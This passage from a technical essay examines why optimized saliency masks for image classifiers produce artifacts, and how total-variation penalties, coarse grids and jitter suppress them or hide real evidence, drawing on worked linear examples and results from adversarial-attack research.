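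Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2020), in *Attack to Explain Deep Representation*, also found recognizable content in adversarial changes, but only after combining many pictures. They argue that a change computed for one picture mostly reflects that picture's peculiarities and reveals little about the classifier in general. So they searched for a single pattern that would push many pictures towards the same chosen class. For each experiment they drew 256 random ImageNet photographs, limited the pattern's overall size, and adjusted it until the average probability of the chosen class reached 0.8. They also periodically strengthened the parts of the pattern that most activated the network's deeper layers.

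For an ordinary VGG-16 network, the patterns gradually came to resemble the chosen class. When the class was "nail", for instance, nail-like shapes emerged. The evidence is mainly selected pictures, and the strengthening step probably helped make the shapes clearer, because it removes the pattern wherever the deeper layers respond weakly. Still, the evidence suggests that a noisy change to one picture can contain a faint trace of something general, and that this trace is hard to find in any single result, such as a free mask.

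### Five percent of the pixels

Ilyas and colleagues worked with small additions to pictures. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, came closer to optimized masks by deleting pixels and leaving the rest unchanged. For each CIFAR-10 picture, they repeatedly removed the pixel the classifier's confidence depended on least, replacing it with the average value over all images, until only 5% of the pixels remained. The remaining pixels define a preservation mask with values of only 0 and 1 and no smoothness penalty, found by stepwise removal instead of gradient descent.

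The remaining pixels looked like scattered dots. Four people who tried to classify 100 such pictures were right 19.2% of the time on average, against 10% for guessing. The classifiers did almost as well as on complete pictures, and were on average slightly more confident. Carter and colleagues then trained new classifiers from scratch on the reduced pictures alone. For the ResNet-18 network, the test accuracies were:

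| Pixels shown | Classifier trained on full pictures | New classifier trained on reduced pictures |
|---|---|---|
| All | 95.2% | not applicable |
| 5%, selected | 94.8% | 95.0% |
| 5%, random | 10.1% | 51.3% |

Results on ImageNet were similar. An Inception v3 network needed on average 9% of a picture to reach 90% confidence, and the pixels it needed were often outside the object, such as in the sky for pictures labelled "traffic light" and "street sign". A network trained on only a selected tenth of each picture reached 71.4% accuracy, compared with about 77% for the standard network on full pictures.

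Carter and colleagues conclude that the dots are genuine statistical patterns in the data. They call the classifiers' reliance on them overinterpretation, and argue that a faithful explanation should show the dots however meaningless they look. An explanation that favours sensible-looking regions could lead users to trust a model they shouldn't.

The retraining result is weaker evidence than it appears. The selection kept the pixels that best supported the first classifier's answer, so a new classifier could learn to recover that answer from the pixels' positions and colours. The same clue was available at test time because the first classifier had selected the test pixels too. A network that recovered the old answers perfectly would score 95.2%, and the new classifiers scored 95.0%. Carter and colleagues found that the selected pixels also worked when the new network had a different architecture,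 which they take as a sign that the patterns belong to the data. But leaked answers would produce the same result, since a different architecture could learn the same clue.

The random pixels don't have this problem, because no classifier chose them. The 51.3% accuracy on them shows that scattered pixels can contain a good deal of real information about the class, but not that the selected dots are what a classifier normally uses.

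Another of their tests makes that harder to believe. They selected pixels with one ResNet-18 and showed them to a second ResNet-18 that differed only in its random starting weights. Accuracy fell from 94.8% to 25.8%. Two other kinds of network scored 29.2% and 27.5%. Carter and colleagues take this as a sign that different networks rely on different patterns. The dots may also be largely blind spots of the first network, like the adversarial bugs described above. All three accuracies are well above the 10% that the original classifier achieved on random pixels, so the networks share some of the signal, but not most of it.

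### Could the pattern have caused this prediction?

Even a pattern that is both predictive and sufficient may not be the reason for a particular answer. In the linear example, any 2,500 positive pixels are enough to produce the full picture's score. We could pick ten such sets with no pixels in common, and each would pass the test. A search that returned one of them would show that the set is sufficient, but the choice of that set over the other nine would be arbitrary.

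Carter and colleagues ran into this problem. For one of their networks, ResNet-20, the selected pixels clustered along the bottom border of the pictures because of how the selection procedure broke ties between equally dispensable pixels. A gradient-based version of the procedure chose pixels near the edges of CIFAR-10 pictures instead. Carter and colleagues correctly reply that every such set is sufficient, since they checked each one with the classifier. But a user who saw a band of pixels along the bottom of a picture would naturally think that the network was relying on that area.

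The sets contain some information about how the networks handle complete pictures. Carter and colleagues found that, at every confidence level they tested, the sufficient sets were smaller for pictures the classifier got wrong, even though it was less confident about those pictures. A small set may therefore be a useful warning of an error, even when the set's location is arbitrary.

To show that a pattern caused a prediction, we would need to remove it from the complete image, without adding a new pattern, and see the prediction change. A preservation mask doesn't do this, because it never tests what the network does when everything except the pattern is present. A deletion mask does remove the pattern, but if the mask is free, it usually adds new structure too. The methods for reducing artifacts try to remove the pattern while adding less new structure.

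### Do adversarially trained classifiers give cleaner masks?

If the artifacts come partly from the classifier, a better classifier might give better masks. The usual approach is adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked pictures with their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on a network for handwritten digits, and its error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. The network's weights also became more localized and easier to interpret.

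The linear case suggests a reason. The worst attack moves the score against the correct label by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so training on attacked pictures favors a small sum. In our example, the background pixels contribute nothing overall to the picture's score but account for 95% of the sum. Unless those pixels help classify other pictures, adversarial training would shrink their weights, which the free mask exploited.

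*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) compares gradient maps for ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet and finds that the ordinary network's map is noisy, while the adversarially trained networks' maps are sparse. For two-layer networks, the paper proves that adversarial training acts like a penalty on the sum of absolute values, which is known to produce sparse solutions. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) also describes robust models' gradients as often sharper and sparser, and says that an explanation's quality depends on the trained model as well as the explanation method.

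These results are about gradients, but a free mask should also benefit, at least in its first steps, because the search follows the gradient multiplied by the difference between the picture and the reference. A cleaner result could still be misleading. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) warns that a very stable map may point to the wrong region, because stability doesn't guarantee that the model uses the right features.

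The closest test with masks is less encouraging. Carter and colleagues applied their pixel-selection method to an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and again found small, meaningless-looking sets of pixels that the network classified with at least 99% confidence. They conclude that robustness alone does not prevent overinterpretation.

The likely explanation is that adversarial training protects a network against small changes to each pixel, whereas a mask can replace a pixel completely. If so, adversarial training should suppress faint masks, such as the one that left the tabby cat fully visible, more effectively than solid speckle. Comparing free masks on two networks that differ only in adversarial training would test this.

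## What does a total-variation penalty suppress, and what does it hide?

Fong and Vedaldi reasoned that a mask with a simple, regular structure can't adapt to a network's artifacts. One way to encourage such a structure is to penalize total variation (TV), which adds up the differences between neighbouring mask values. The idea comes from image processing, where TV has long been used to remove noise.

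### The penalty and its geometry

Fong and Vedaldi add this term to the deletion objective:

μ · Σ_u ( |m(u) − m(u→)|^β + |m(u) − m(u↓)|^β )

Here u→ is the pixel to the right of u, u↓ is the pixel below it, and μ is the weight of the penalty. They set β = 3 and μ = 0.01, which is 100 times the weight of their size penalty. Dabkowski and Gal use squares instead of cubes:

TV(m) = Σ (m(i,j) − m(i,j+1))² + Σ (m(i,j) − m(i+1,j))²

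They give this sum a weight of 10 when they train the network that produces the masks. The weight can't apply to the sum exactly as printed, because a sharply outlined square of 50 by 50 pixels would then add 2,000 to the loss, far more than the classifier terms could plausibly offset. They presumably rescaled the sum.

When every pixel is either fully kept or fully hidden, the exponent has no effect, because each difference is 0 or 1. TV is then the number of sides where a hidden pixel touches a kept one. An isolated hidden pixel has four such sides, so 100 of them have a TV of 400. A 10 × 10 block of hidden pixels has a TV of only 40, because only the sides on its outline touch kept pixels. In general, an n × n block has a TV of 4n, or 4/n per hidden pixel.

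The TV penalty can reverse the result of the earlier linear example, in which hiding one positive background pixel improved the objective by 0.001. With a TV weight of 0.001, hiding an isolated pixel adds a penalty of 0.004, so it now makes the objective worse. If the object is a 50 × 50 square, hiding all of it still gains 2.5 and adds a TV penalty of only 0.2.

| Mask | Objective without TV | Total variation | Objective with TV |
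|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing hidden | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Object hidden | 7.5 | 200 | 7.7 |
| Free mask | −16.3 | about 47,500 | about 31.2 |

At these weights, hiding a background clump of positive pixels still improves the objective if the clump has more pixels than exposed sides. Hiding a 4 × 4 block makes no difference, and hiding a 5 × 5 block helps slightly. A random background contains few clumps that large and compact, but a real network's contributions are probably correlated between neighbours, which would make such clumps more common. The penalty favours large, compact regions, whether or not the classifier relied on them.

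### Why faint patterns survive

The table assumes fully hidden pixels, but gradient descent can also fade a pixel partway, and then the exponent matters. Suppose we fade an isolated positive pixel by a fraction t while its four neighbours stay fully visible. The gain is 0.001·t. Under the squared penalty the cost is 0.004·t², so the change in the objective is

−0.001·t + 0.004·t²

which is lowest at t = 1/8. The search therefore fades the pixel by one eighth instead of leaving it alone. If the penalty uses absolute differences (β = 1), the cost is 0.004·t. This is four times the gain however small t is, so the pixel stays untouched.

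Squaring a small number makes it much smaller, so a squared penalty adds almost nothing for the first slight fade, while the benefit of that fade is proportional to its size. Cubing shrinks the penalty for small differences even further.

| Penalty | Cost of a difference of 0.1 | Fade of an isolated positive pixel | Fall in score from the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute (β = 1) | 0.1 | none | almost none |
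| Squared (β = 2) | 0.01 | 12.5% | at least 11.9 |
| Cubed (β = 3) | 0.001 | 28.9% | at least 27.5 |

The last column gives the total effect of all 23,838 positive background pixels. The figures are minimums because a positive pixel next to other faded pixels fades more than an isolated one. Without a TV penalty, the background lowered the score by 95.4, so both penalties suppress most of the artifact. But hiding the object lowers the score by only 10, so even under the squared penalty the background contributes more to the drop than the object. A fade of one eighth is also easy to miss in the picture and in the mask.

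A heavier penalty reduces the fading, but by a smaller factor when β is larger. Raising the weight tenfold, to 0.01, cuts the fade of an isolated pixel from 12.5% to 1.25% under the squared penalty, but only from 28.9% to 9.1% under the cubed one.

The exponent also affects outlines. A sharp edge, where the mask jumps from 0 to 1, adds 1 per side to all three penalties. If the mask makes the same change in ten equal steps, it still adds 1 to the absolute penalty, but only 0.1 to the squared one and 0.01 to the cubed one. The higher exponents therefore favor blurred outlines. This fits Dabkowski and Gal's complaint that optimizing a mask separately for each image requires a large TV penalty to prevent artifacts, and that the resulting masks are blurry and imprecise.

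The sharp marks in Fong and Vedaldi's maypole picture appeared despite β = 3 and a TV weight of 0.01, and faintness doesn't explain them. The penalty could have been too weak to prevent them. One isolated, fully hidden mask value adds 0.04 to the TV penalty, while the search minimizes the total probability of five classes, which can be almost 1 at the start. Nearly 25 isolated marks could therefore still improve the objective if they destroyed the prediction. This estimate ignores the size penalty, which is much smaller.

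### What can a smoothness limit guarantee?

Gupta and colleagues prove, in a simple setting, that limiting total variation can prevent a mask from justifying the wrong label. A linear classifier assigns the label +1 or −1 according to the sign of a weighted sum of d inputs. A binary mask keeps some inputs and sets the rest to zero. It certifies a label if the weighted sum over the kept inputs has that label's sign.

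Without a limit on its shape, a mask can usually certify either label. If the correct label is +1, keeping only the positive contributions certifies it, but keeping only the negative ones certifies −1. Gupta and colleagues therefore arrange the inputs in a line and consider masks with a TV of at most 2, which keep one unbroken interval. They then show that, after a random shuffle of the inputs:

- an interval of length on the order of (1/γ²)·log(1/δ) certifies the correct label with probability at least 1 − δ;
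- with probability at least 1 − δ, no interval of length on the order of (1/γ²)·log(d/δ) certifies the wrong label.

The number γ is the classifier's margin, the smallest amount by which its score favours the correct label on any example in the dataset. The theorem assumes γ is positive, so the classifier makes no mistakes on that dataset. It also assumes the input and weight vectors each have length 1 and no entry in either is larger than 10/√d, which prevents a few inputs from dominating the sum.

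The proof works because shuffling makes any interval a random sample of the contributions. The average contribution favours the correct label, so the average of a long enough sample almost always does too. The second length contains log(d/δ) because it must rule out a misleading result in every possible interval, whereas the first concerns only one interval.

To estimate these lengths, we can shuffle the 50,176 pixels of our linear example into a line. By a normal approximation, a given interval of about 1,100 pixels supports the correct label with 95% probability. To be 95% sure that no interval supports the wrong label, we need intervals of about 7,700 pixels, or 15% of the picture. At 100 pixels, more than a quarter of intervals support the wrong label, although their TV is just as low. So the guarantee depends on length as well as smoothness, whereas the size penalty in a mask search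 favors the smallest region that works.

The theorem also says nothing about where the evidence is, because after the shuffle almost any sufficiently long interval certifies the correct label.

Real pictures aren't shuffled either. If the contributions against the correct label all lie in one area, such as a second animal beside the first, a single compact mask can select them. In a deep network, the mask's outline might also resemble something, which a linear sum can't represent. The theorem covers only binary masks, so it doesn't exclude faint patterns. Gupta and colleagues treat the theorem as a simple illustration. Their mask that turned a bird into a "frog" was optimized with a TV penalty, although they found that the penalty improved soundness on real networks.

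### Smooth changes can still be attacks

*Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022), a survey of attacks on real objects, reports that unconstrained attacks tend to look abrupt and noisy. Many researchers who design attacks therefore add a TV penalty to make the changes smoother and less conspicuous. The penalty restricts these attacks, as it does the mask search, but they can still succeed.

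Pooladian, Finlay and colleagues (2019), in *A principled approach for generating adversarial images under non-smooth dissimilarity metrics*, used TV to measure the size of an attack. Their method starts with an image the classifier already gets wrong and moves it step by step towards the original. Each step reduces the TV of the difference between the two, while another term in the objective keeps the image misclassified. For ImageNet, they required the correct label to fall outside the classifier's top five predictions.

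Pooladian and colleagues used absolute differences, the version of TV that leaves isolated pixels alone in our example. A change with low TV by this measure is mostly flat patches with few jumps. They describe the results as a new class of imperceptible attacks that exploit information in neighbouring pixels. A change with low TV can therefore still fool the classifier.

This doesn't quite prove that a mask with low TV can do the same. The attack limits the TV of the change in the picture, δ, and a mask m with reference r changes the picture x by δ = (1−m)·(r−x). On textured fur with a black reference, a smooth mask produces a textured change, because it darkens bright hairs more than dark ones. The mask would need to be rough to produce a flat change. But in a clear sky with a constant reference, r−x is nearly constant, so a smooth mask produces a smooth change. The attack is therefore most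 relevant to plain backgrounds, where artifacts are also easiest to recognize.

Other researchers have found smooth attacks using different definitions of smoothness. *Smooth Adversarial Examples* (2019) presents an attack whose changes are smooth wherever the picture is smooth and reports that it still performs well on standard measures. *SmoothFool* (2019) measures roughness by the energy in a change's high frequencies (its rapid variation from pixel to pixel) and searches for attacks with little roughness. The review *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) reports that deep classifiers are more sensitive to low-frequency changes than to high-frequency ones.

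*Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017) offers evidence in favour of TV. Its defence randomly drops some of an attacked picture's pixels, then reconstructs a low-TV picture that matches the remaining ones. In the paper's example, the attack pattern in the background almost disappears. But that attack was computed without the smoothing step. In a mask search, the penalty is part of the objective from the start, so the search can arrive at whatever disturbance incurs the lowest penalty.

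### Small, thin and scattered evidence

The TV penalty suppresses speckle because speckle has a long boundary for its area, and it can suppress some evidence for the same reason. In the linear example, suppose we raise the TV weight to 0.01 to remove larger background clumps. Hiding the 50 × 50 object still gains 2.5, and the penalty is now 2. Hiding a 25 × 25 object with equally strong pixels gains only 0.625 and adds a penalty of 1, so a mask that can only hide pixels fully would leave it out.

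Fong and Vedaldi noticed this problem when they tested whether a mask's strongest point fell on the labelled object. Their method didn't produce clear masks for very small objects. They blame the size and TV penalties together, but this is an impression from looking at examples, not a measurement. TV is probably the larger obstacle at their settings. With the size weight of 0.001 used in these tests, hiding a single isolated mask value adds 0.001 to the size penalty, while with their usual TV weight it adds 0.04 to the TV penalty.

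The total-variation (TV) penalty is large relative to the gain from hiding a thin object, even a long one. At the original TV weight of 0.001, hiding a line 100 pixels long and one pixel wide gains 0.1 in the linear example but adds a penalty of 0.202. The gain exceeds the penalty only when the line is at least three pixels wide. A penalty intended to keep marks out of the sky around a maypole therefore also makes the mask less likely to cover the pole.

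Evidence spread over several places is at a similar disadvantage, because each region has its own outline. Four separate squares of 25 × 25 pixels cover the same area as one 50 × 50 square but have twice the TV. The search may drop one of them, or join neighbouring regions by hiding the gap between them. A user could then conclude that the classifier relied on one large area when it had used several small ones.

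### Masks drawn to corners

TV counts only the sides between two pixels inside the picture, so a side that lies along the border adds nothing to the penalty. A 50 × 50 block has a penalty of 200 in the middle of a picture, 150 against an edge and 100 in a corner. If several positions have almost the same effect on the classifier, this difference can determine where the block ends up.

Sagemüller and Verdier show a photograph of a dog in which strong smoothing has drawn the mask into a corner. The mask still includes enough of the dog's head to preserve the classification, but its highest value lies in front of the nose. They smoothed their masks with a Gaussian filter instead of adding a TV penalty, but they explain the effect in terms of TV: when a spot is centred on a corner, three quarters of its edge lies outside the picture and doesn't count toward the TV.

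The drift had a large effect in one of their tests on 100 photographs. They used a version of their method that combines preservation and deletion, with a 7-pixel filter, and checked whether the highest point of the mask lay on the labelled object. It did in 52.4% of cases, worse than the 71.4% from always pointing at the centre. After they suppressed the mask near the borders, the figure rose to 76.4%.

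That correction assumes that objects are usually near the middle, and they acknowledge that it prevents the method from locating objects near the border. For a TV penalty, a less restrictive correction would be to treat everything outside the picture as kept. A block in the corner would then receive the same penalty as one in the middle, because all four of its sides would count.

### Choosing the weight

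Strengthening the total-variation penalty suppresses artifacts but eventually removes evidence too, and the definition of a mask doesn't determine how strong the penalty should be. Sagemüller and Verdier say there is no way to know beforehand how smooth a mask needs to be. Fong and Vedaldi changed β from 3 to 2 and increased the size weight tenfold for their tests on locating objects.

In *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, Phang, Park and Geras (2020) chose the total-variation (TV) weight by random search. They trained networks to produce masks, tried TV weights from 0 to 0.05, and selected the settings whose masks best matched boxes people had drawn around the objects. The best weight depended on the training objective and on whether the classifier stayed fixed. It was 0.05 for a network trained to lower a fixed classifier's confidence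 in the correct class, and zero for one trained to make a changing set of classifiers as uncertain as possible.

Choosing the weight this way is reasonable if the goal is to locate objects. For explaining a classifier, it assumes that the classifier relies on the object. If a classifier recognizes polar bears by the snow, a weight that moves the mask from the snow to the bear will score better in the search.

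Sagemüller and Verdier suggest choosing the amount of smoothing without boxes, by increasing it until the cluster of very high scores from adversarial masks disappears. This worked for one version of their method, but for another only after they corrected the drift towards the borders. The criterion can show when smoothing is too weak, but the scores don't similarly show when smoothing has begun to erase small or thin evidence.

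## What does a low-resolution mask rule out, and what gets through?

A total-variation penalty discourages rough masks, but the search can still return one if it lowers the score enough. Fong and Vedaldi therefore also built the mask from a coarse grid. Such a grid can't produce most speckled masks, so the search can't return them no matter how much they would lower the score.

### Building the mask

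Fong and Vedaldi's search adjusts a 28 by 28 grid of values. At each step, the program enlarges the grid to 224 by 224 and blurs it with a Gaussian filter (standard deviation 5 pixels), which replaces each value with a weighted average of the values around it. The enlarged mask then blends the picture with the reference as usual. The gradient passes back through the blur and the enlargement to the coarse grid, so the search has 784 unknowns instead of 50,176. If every value were 0 or 1, the number of possible masks would have 237 digits instead of 15,105.

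The blur makes the mask even coarser than the grid. If the search hides only one cell, the blur spreads the effect over a wider area, and even the centre of the cell is only about 30% hidden. Hiding a spot almost completely takes a block of about three by three cells, which is 24 pixels across.

*RISE* (2018) explains a prediction with many random masks instead of one optimized mask, but it also starts from low-resolution masks, for the same reason. It warns that masking pixels independently can cause adversarial effects, in which slight changes to pixel values greatly shift the classifier's confidence. It therefore draws small random grids and enlarges them by bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring values and avoids sharp edges.

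### When neighbouring pixels cancel

By the chain rule, the gradient for a coarse mask value is the sum of the local contributions in its cell. In the earlier linear example, ignoring the blur for now, a cell entirely on the object contributes 64 × 0.004 = 0.256 to the score. Hiding it removes that contribution but adds a size penalty of 64 × 0.003 = 0.192, so the objective improves by 0.064.

In a background cell, the positive and negative pixels mostly cancel. Their sum has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.004 × √64 = 0.032. Hiding the cell improves the objective only if the sum exceeds 0.192, or six standard deviations, which requires at least 57 of the 64 pixels to be positive. The chance that any of the roughly 745 background cells meets this condition is about 3 in 100 million. The blur averages over more pixels, which cuts the standard deviation to about 0.013 and makes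 such a cell even rarer.

If the object's corner lies on a corner of the grid, the coarse mask hides 36 cells, all on the object. The objective is then 7.7, close to the 7.5 for hiding the object exactly. The free mask achieves a much better objective, −16.3, but the coarse mask is a much better explanation.

Fading doesn't avoid the limit either. A squared TV penalty lets single pixels fade slightly, but in a low-resolution mask a pixel can't fade without its neighbours. Fading a whole background cell reduces the gain and the penalty in proportion.

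The coarse grid also removes the regular pattern that strided layers produce. In Herdt and colleagues' example with a blank input, every 8 by 8 cell has the same sum, so a coarse mask can't separate the positive pixels from the negative ones. The coarse mask can lower the output only to 0, by hiding everything, whereas the free mask reached −64.

The size penalty is still essential. Without it, the search would hide every background cell with a positive sum, and the score would fall by about 9.5, almost as much as the object contributes. If the penalty were a tenth as large, the search would still hide about a quarter of the background cells.

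The result also depends on contributions that change sign within a cell. Suppose the background pixels come in square clumps that share a sign and fit neatly into the cells:

| Clump size | Chance that hiding a background cell helps | Expected background cells hidden | Fall in score from them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | about 4 in 100 billion | almost none | almost none |
| 2 × 2 | about 1 in 3,900 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
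| 4 × 4 | 1 in 16 | 47 | 11.9 |
| 8 × 8 | 1 in 2 | 373 | 95.4 |

When the clumps are 4 by 4 pixels, the mask hides more cells in the background than on the object. When they are as large as the cells, the background lowers the score as much as it did with a free mask. Larger cells would restore the cancellation but make the mask less precise.

### Filtering a full-resolution mask

A Gaussian filter can also smooth a mask that has one value per pixel. The simplest way is to filter the mask after every step of gradient descent, but the blurring then accumulates. Over 300 steps, a filter of width 1 blurs an early detail as much as one pass of a filter of width 17. A detail stays sharp only if later gradient steps keep restoring it, so the smoothness of the final mask depends on the number and size of the steps as well as on the filter.

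The alternative is to include the filter in the definition of the mask. The search adjusts an unfiltered mask, but the classifier only receives pictures masked with a copy that has been filtered once. Backpropagation applies the filter to the gradient, so each unfiltered value responds to a weighted average of the contributions around it, much as a coarse value responds to the sum over its cell.

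*Smooth Adversarial Examples* compares similar options for attacks. It argues against relying on a penalty, because a penalty usually links only nearby pixels, so smoothing takes many steps to spread across the picture. Its quick version smooths the gradient at each step. On InceptionV3, this lowered the attack's success rate from 100% to 96% and raised the average size of the change from 1.80 to 2.10. When the paper built the filter into the definition of a different attack, success stayed at 99% and the average change shrank from 4.91 to 3.00. The unsmoothed version of that second attack was far from optimal, since the simpler unsmoothed attack needed an average change of only 1.80, so the result doesn't show that smoothing makes attacks more efficient.

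Unlike a coarse grid, filtering works with regions of any shape. *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality More Than the Choice of Perturbation-based* (2024) uses it for masks made of irregular image segments, which enlarging a small grid can't produce. The paper reports that a Gaussian of width 10 gives masks about as smooth as those from enlarging a 7 by 7 grid. These masks aren't optimized, so the comparison is only about smoothness.

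### Smooth masks that can still reach 1

Ordinary filtering weakens small marks. For example, suppose a one-dimensional mask has a single 1 among zeros, and the filter's weights fall from 1 at the centre to 0 ten pixels away, in steps of 0.1. The weights add up to 10, so after normalization the mark's peak is only 0.1. This is a problem for Fong and colleagues, who want masks that are close to binary.

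They replace the weighted average with a maximum:

m(u) = max over v of k(u−v) · m̄(v)

Here m̄ is the mask that the search adjusts, and k is a kernel that equals 1 at its centre and decreases with distance. In the example, the mark keeps its peak of 1 and slopes down by 0.1 per pixel on each side. Fong and colleagues prove that, in general, m is 1 wherever m̄ is 1, and m never changes faster than the kernel does. With the example's kernel, neighbouring mask values can never differ by more than 0.1. The kernel they use is flat in the middle and then falls off smoothly, so keeping one pixel means keeping a soft-edged disc around it.

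A true maximum passes the gradient back to a single value, as max-pooling layers do, which makes optimization difficult. Fong and colleagues therefore use a smooth maximum, an average in which larger values have exponentially larger weights:

smax(f) = Σ f·exp(f/T) / Σ exp(f/T)

This approaches an ordinary average as T grows and the maximum as T shrinks. They set 1/T to about 20, which is enough to keep the peak of an isolated mark almost exactly at 1. They also store m̄ on a coarse grid and enlarge it, so their method combines both kinds of limit.

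The proof is about smoothness, so it doesn't guarantee that a smooth mask marks evidence. A faint, gradual mask also meets the smoothness condition, although a separate constraint on area pushes mask values towards 0 or 1.

### Smooth attacks still work

Research on attacks gives some evidence of how real networks respond to smooth patterns. In *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018) built their changes only from cosine waves that vary slowly across the picture. When they kept one eighth of the frequencies in each direction, each colour channel had 28 × 28 values, as many as Fong and Vedaldi's grid. The shortest remaining wave repeats every 16 pixels, as does a row of cells that alternate between hidden and kept.

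| Frequencies kept in each direction | Unknowns | Mean squared change | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 150,528 | 0.0000278 | 100% |
| 1/8 | 2,352 | 0.0000694 | 100% |
| 1/16 | 588 | 0.000161 | 95.5% |
| 1/32 | 147 | 0.000156 | 56.0% |

With one eighth of the frequencies, the attack still succeeded every time, and its squared change was only 2.5 times that of the unrestricted attack. In our linear example, an attack with 1/64 of the unknowns would need 64 times the squared change if neighbouring sensitivities had random signs. The much smaller measured ratio suggests that neighbouring sensitivities in a real network often share a sign and so don't cancel within a cell. The comparison is rough, because real networks aren't linear and a mask also weights each sensitivity by the difference between the picture and the reference.

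Guo and colleagues also added random noise to 1,000 ImageNet pictures. Low-frequency noise changed a ResNet-50 network's prediction more often than ordinary pixel noise of the same overall size did. The effect was strongest when the noise was limited to about the lowest eighth of the frequencies, so a 28 by 28 grid allows patterns at roughly the scale to which the network was most sensitive.

Fong and Vedaldi's additional blur weakens the finest of these patterns, reducing a wave that repeats every 16 pixels to about 15% of its amplitude. But a wave that repeats every 32 pixels keeps about 62%, and attacks restricted to waves at least that long still succeeded in 95.5% of cases. Those attacks had only 588 unknowns, fewer than the mask's 784, so reducing the number of unknowns gives little protection by itself.

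Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, tested whether such attacks benefit from having fewer unknowns or from using low frequencies specifically. They compared equal-sized sets of low, middle, high and random frequencies, and the low frequencies always worked best. They found the same trends when they smoothed the perturbations with a Gaussian filter, and when they shrank them and enlarged them again by bilinear interpolation. The second method is close to how a low-resolution mask works.

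Smoothing did weaken attacks on an ordinary network. But low-frequency attacks worked about as well on adversarially trained networks as on ordinary ones. Sharma and colleagues conclude that adversarial training mainly protects against fine patterns. If so, it may add little to a low-resolution mask, which already excludes those patterns. *Smooth Adversarial Examples*, however, found that smoothing also weakened attacks on an adversarially trained InceptionV3, lowering the success rate of one attack from 100% to 69% and of another from 95% to 75%. The two papers define smoothness differently and limit the attacks in different ways, so their results don't settle whether adversarial training adds much to a low-resolution mask.

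A coarse grid may suppress artifacts better on small pictures. On CIFAR-10, whose pictures are only 32 pixels wide, Sharma and colleagues found that restricting an attack to 8 by 8 frequencies cut its success against an adversarially trained network from 54.6% to 37.0%. On pictures that small, though, a coarse grid also leaves very little detail in the mask.

### Which attacks could a mask reproduce?

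None of these experiments used masks, which can't choose colours as freely as an attack can. As with Pooladian and colleagues' attacks, the results on slow waves apply most directly to plain backgrounds with a constant reference. They apply much less to a blurred reference, because the mask can only fade detail that the blur removes and can't add a slow wave.

The attacks in *Smooth Adversarial Examples* resemble a mask's effect more closely on textured areas, because they can be noisy there and sharp across edges. Shown alone, their changes contain a faint copy of the original picture, as would the change made by a smooth mask with a constant reference. But the attacks can also strengthen the picture's texture or shift its colours, while the mask can only fade the picture. Their success rate of 98% to 99% on two ordinary ImageNet networks therefore probably overstates what a mask could do.

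Attacks made of small patches are less comparable, because they depend on choosing the colours inside each patch, which a mask can't do. Nemcovsky, Mendelson and Baskin (2024), in *Sparse patches adversarial attacks via extrapolating point-wise information*, changed at most 224 pixels of a 224 by 224 picture, or 0.4% of its area. On an ordinary ResNet-50, changing 128 separate pixels was enough to fool the network every time. Attacks made of 2 by 2 or 4 by 4 patches succeeded somewhat less often. Grouping pixels therefore weakens an attack only moderately, at least for patches up to half the width of a grid cell.

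An attack can also be both fairly compact and fairly smooth. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓₚ Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (Eilers, Duhme and Jiang, 2026) compared ways of measuring the size of a change, from adding up absolute values (p = 1) to using squares (p = 2). Every attack was adjusted to cut a network's accuracy to a third of its normal level. Across nine networks and four datasets, values of p between about 1.3 and 1.5 gave the best combination of compactness and smoothness. These results also concern changes with freely chosen colours, but they are a reason not to treat a compact, smooth shape as proof that a mask has found evidence.

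### Details smaller than a cell

The averaging that removes speckle also removes small pieces of evidence. In the linear example, a line one pixel wide contributes only 0.032 to each cell it crosses, no more than the typical random variation of a background cell. The cell would be worth hiding only if each pixel of the line mattered more than six times as much as an object pixel. At the original TV weight, a line was worth hiding once it was three pixels wide, but on the grid it has to be seven pixels wide, even if it lines up perfectly with the cells.

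A small lesion in a medical scan could disappear in the same way. Suppose it measures 5 by 5 pixels and each pixel contributes 0.02, five times as much as an object pixel, for a total of 0.5. That is more than enough to justify hiding one cell. But with Fong and Vedaldi's blur, hiding the cell reduces the total by only about 0.16, less than the size penalty of 0.192, so the mask leaves the lesion out. The TV penalty alone would not have kept it out. The grid may therefore be another reason Fong and Vedaldi had trouble with very small objects.

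If a small detail is important enough to appear in the mask, its surroundings appear with it, so the user can't tell which part of the patch the classifier relied on. Evidence for and against a class can also cancel within a cell, so a cell with two strong but opposing details can look the same as an empty one.

One of Fong and Vedaldi's own tests comes close to this limit. They had noticed that their masks seemed to cover animals' faces more than their feet, so they took 3,558 pictures from 76 animal classes and averaged the mask over a 5-by-5-pixel window around each labelled eye and foot. In all 76 classes, the mask hid the eyes more than the feet. This supports their claim about faces, but it can't show that the classifier relied on the eyes themselves, because the window is smaller than one grid cell and the blur spreads each value further.

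Enlargement also makes a mask look more precise than it is, because interpolation turns a few coarse values into a smooth outline at full resolution. Gupta and colleagues note that masks enlarged in this way look better. Any remaining artifacts are also harder to recognize. A user who sees speckle in a free mask has reason to suspect a problem, but in the example with clumps of 4 by 4 pixels, the 47 background cells would appear as soft, rounded patches, much like the patch on the object.

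## Do jitter and random replacement content prevent artifacts?

Fong and Vedaldi also tried to prevent artifacts without limiting the mask's shape. They treat an explanation as a kind of prediction, which should generalize. If hiding a region explains a classifier's answer, hiding almost the same region should have almost the same effect. A pattern fitted to single pixels, however, may stop working when it moves. They therefore replaced the class score in the deletion objective with its average over small random shifts, called jitter. Other researchers have applied the same idea to the reference image by changing it at random during the search.

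Fong and Vedaldi used jitter together with a total-variation (TV) penalty and a coarse grid, and their experiments don't isolate the effect of jitter. For a linear classifier, we can calculate that effect on its own.

### What moves, the picture or the mask?

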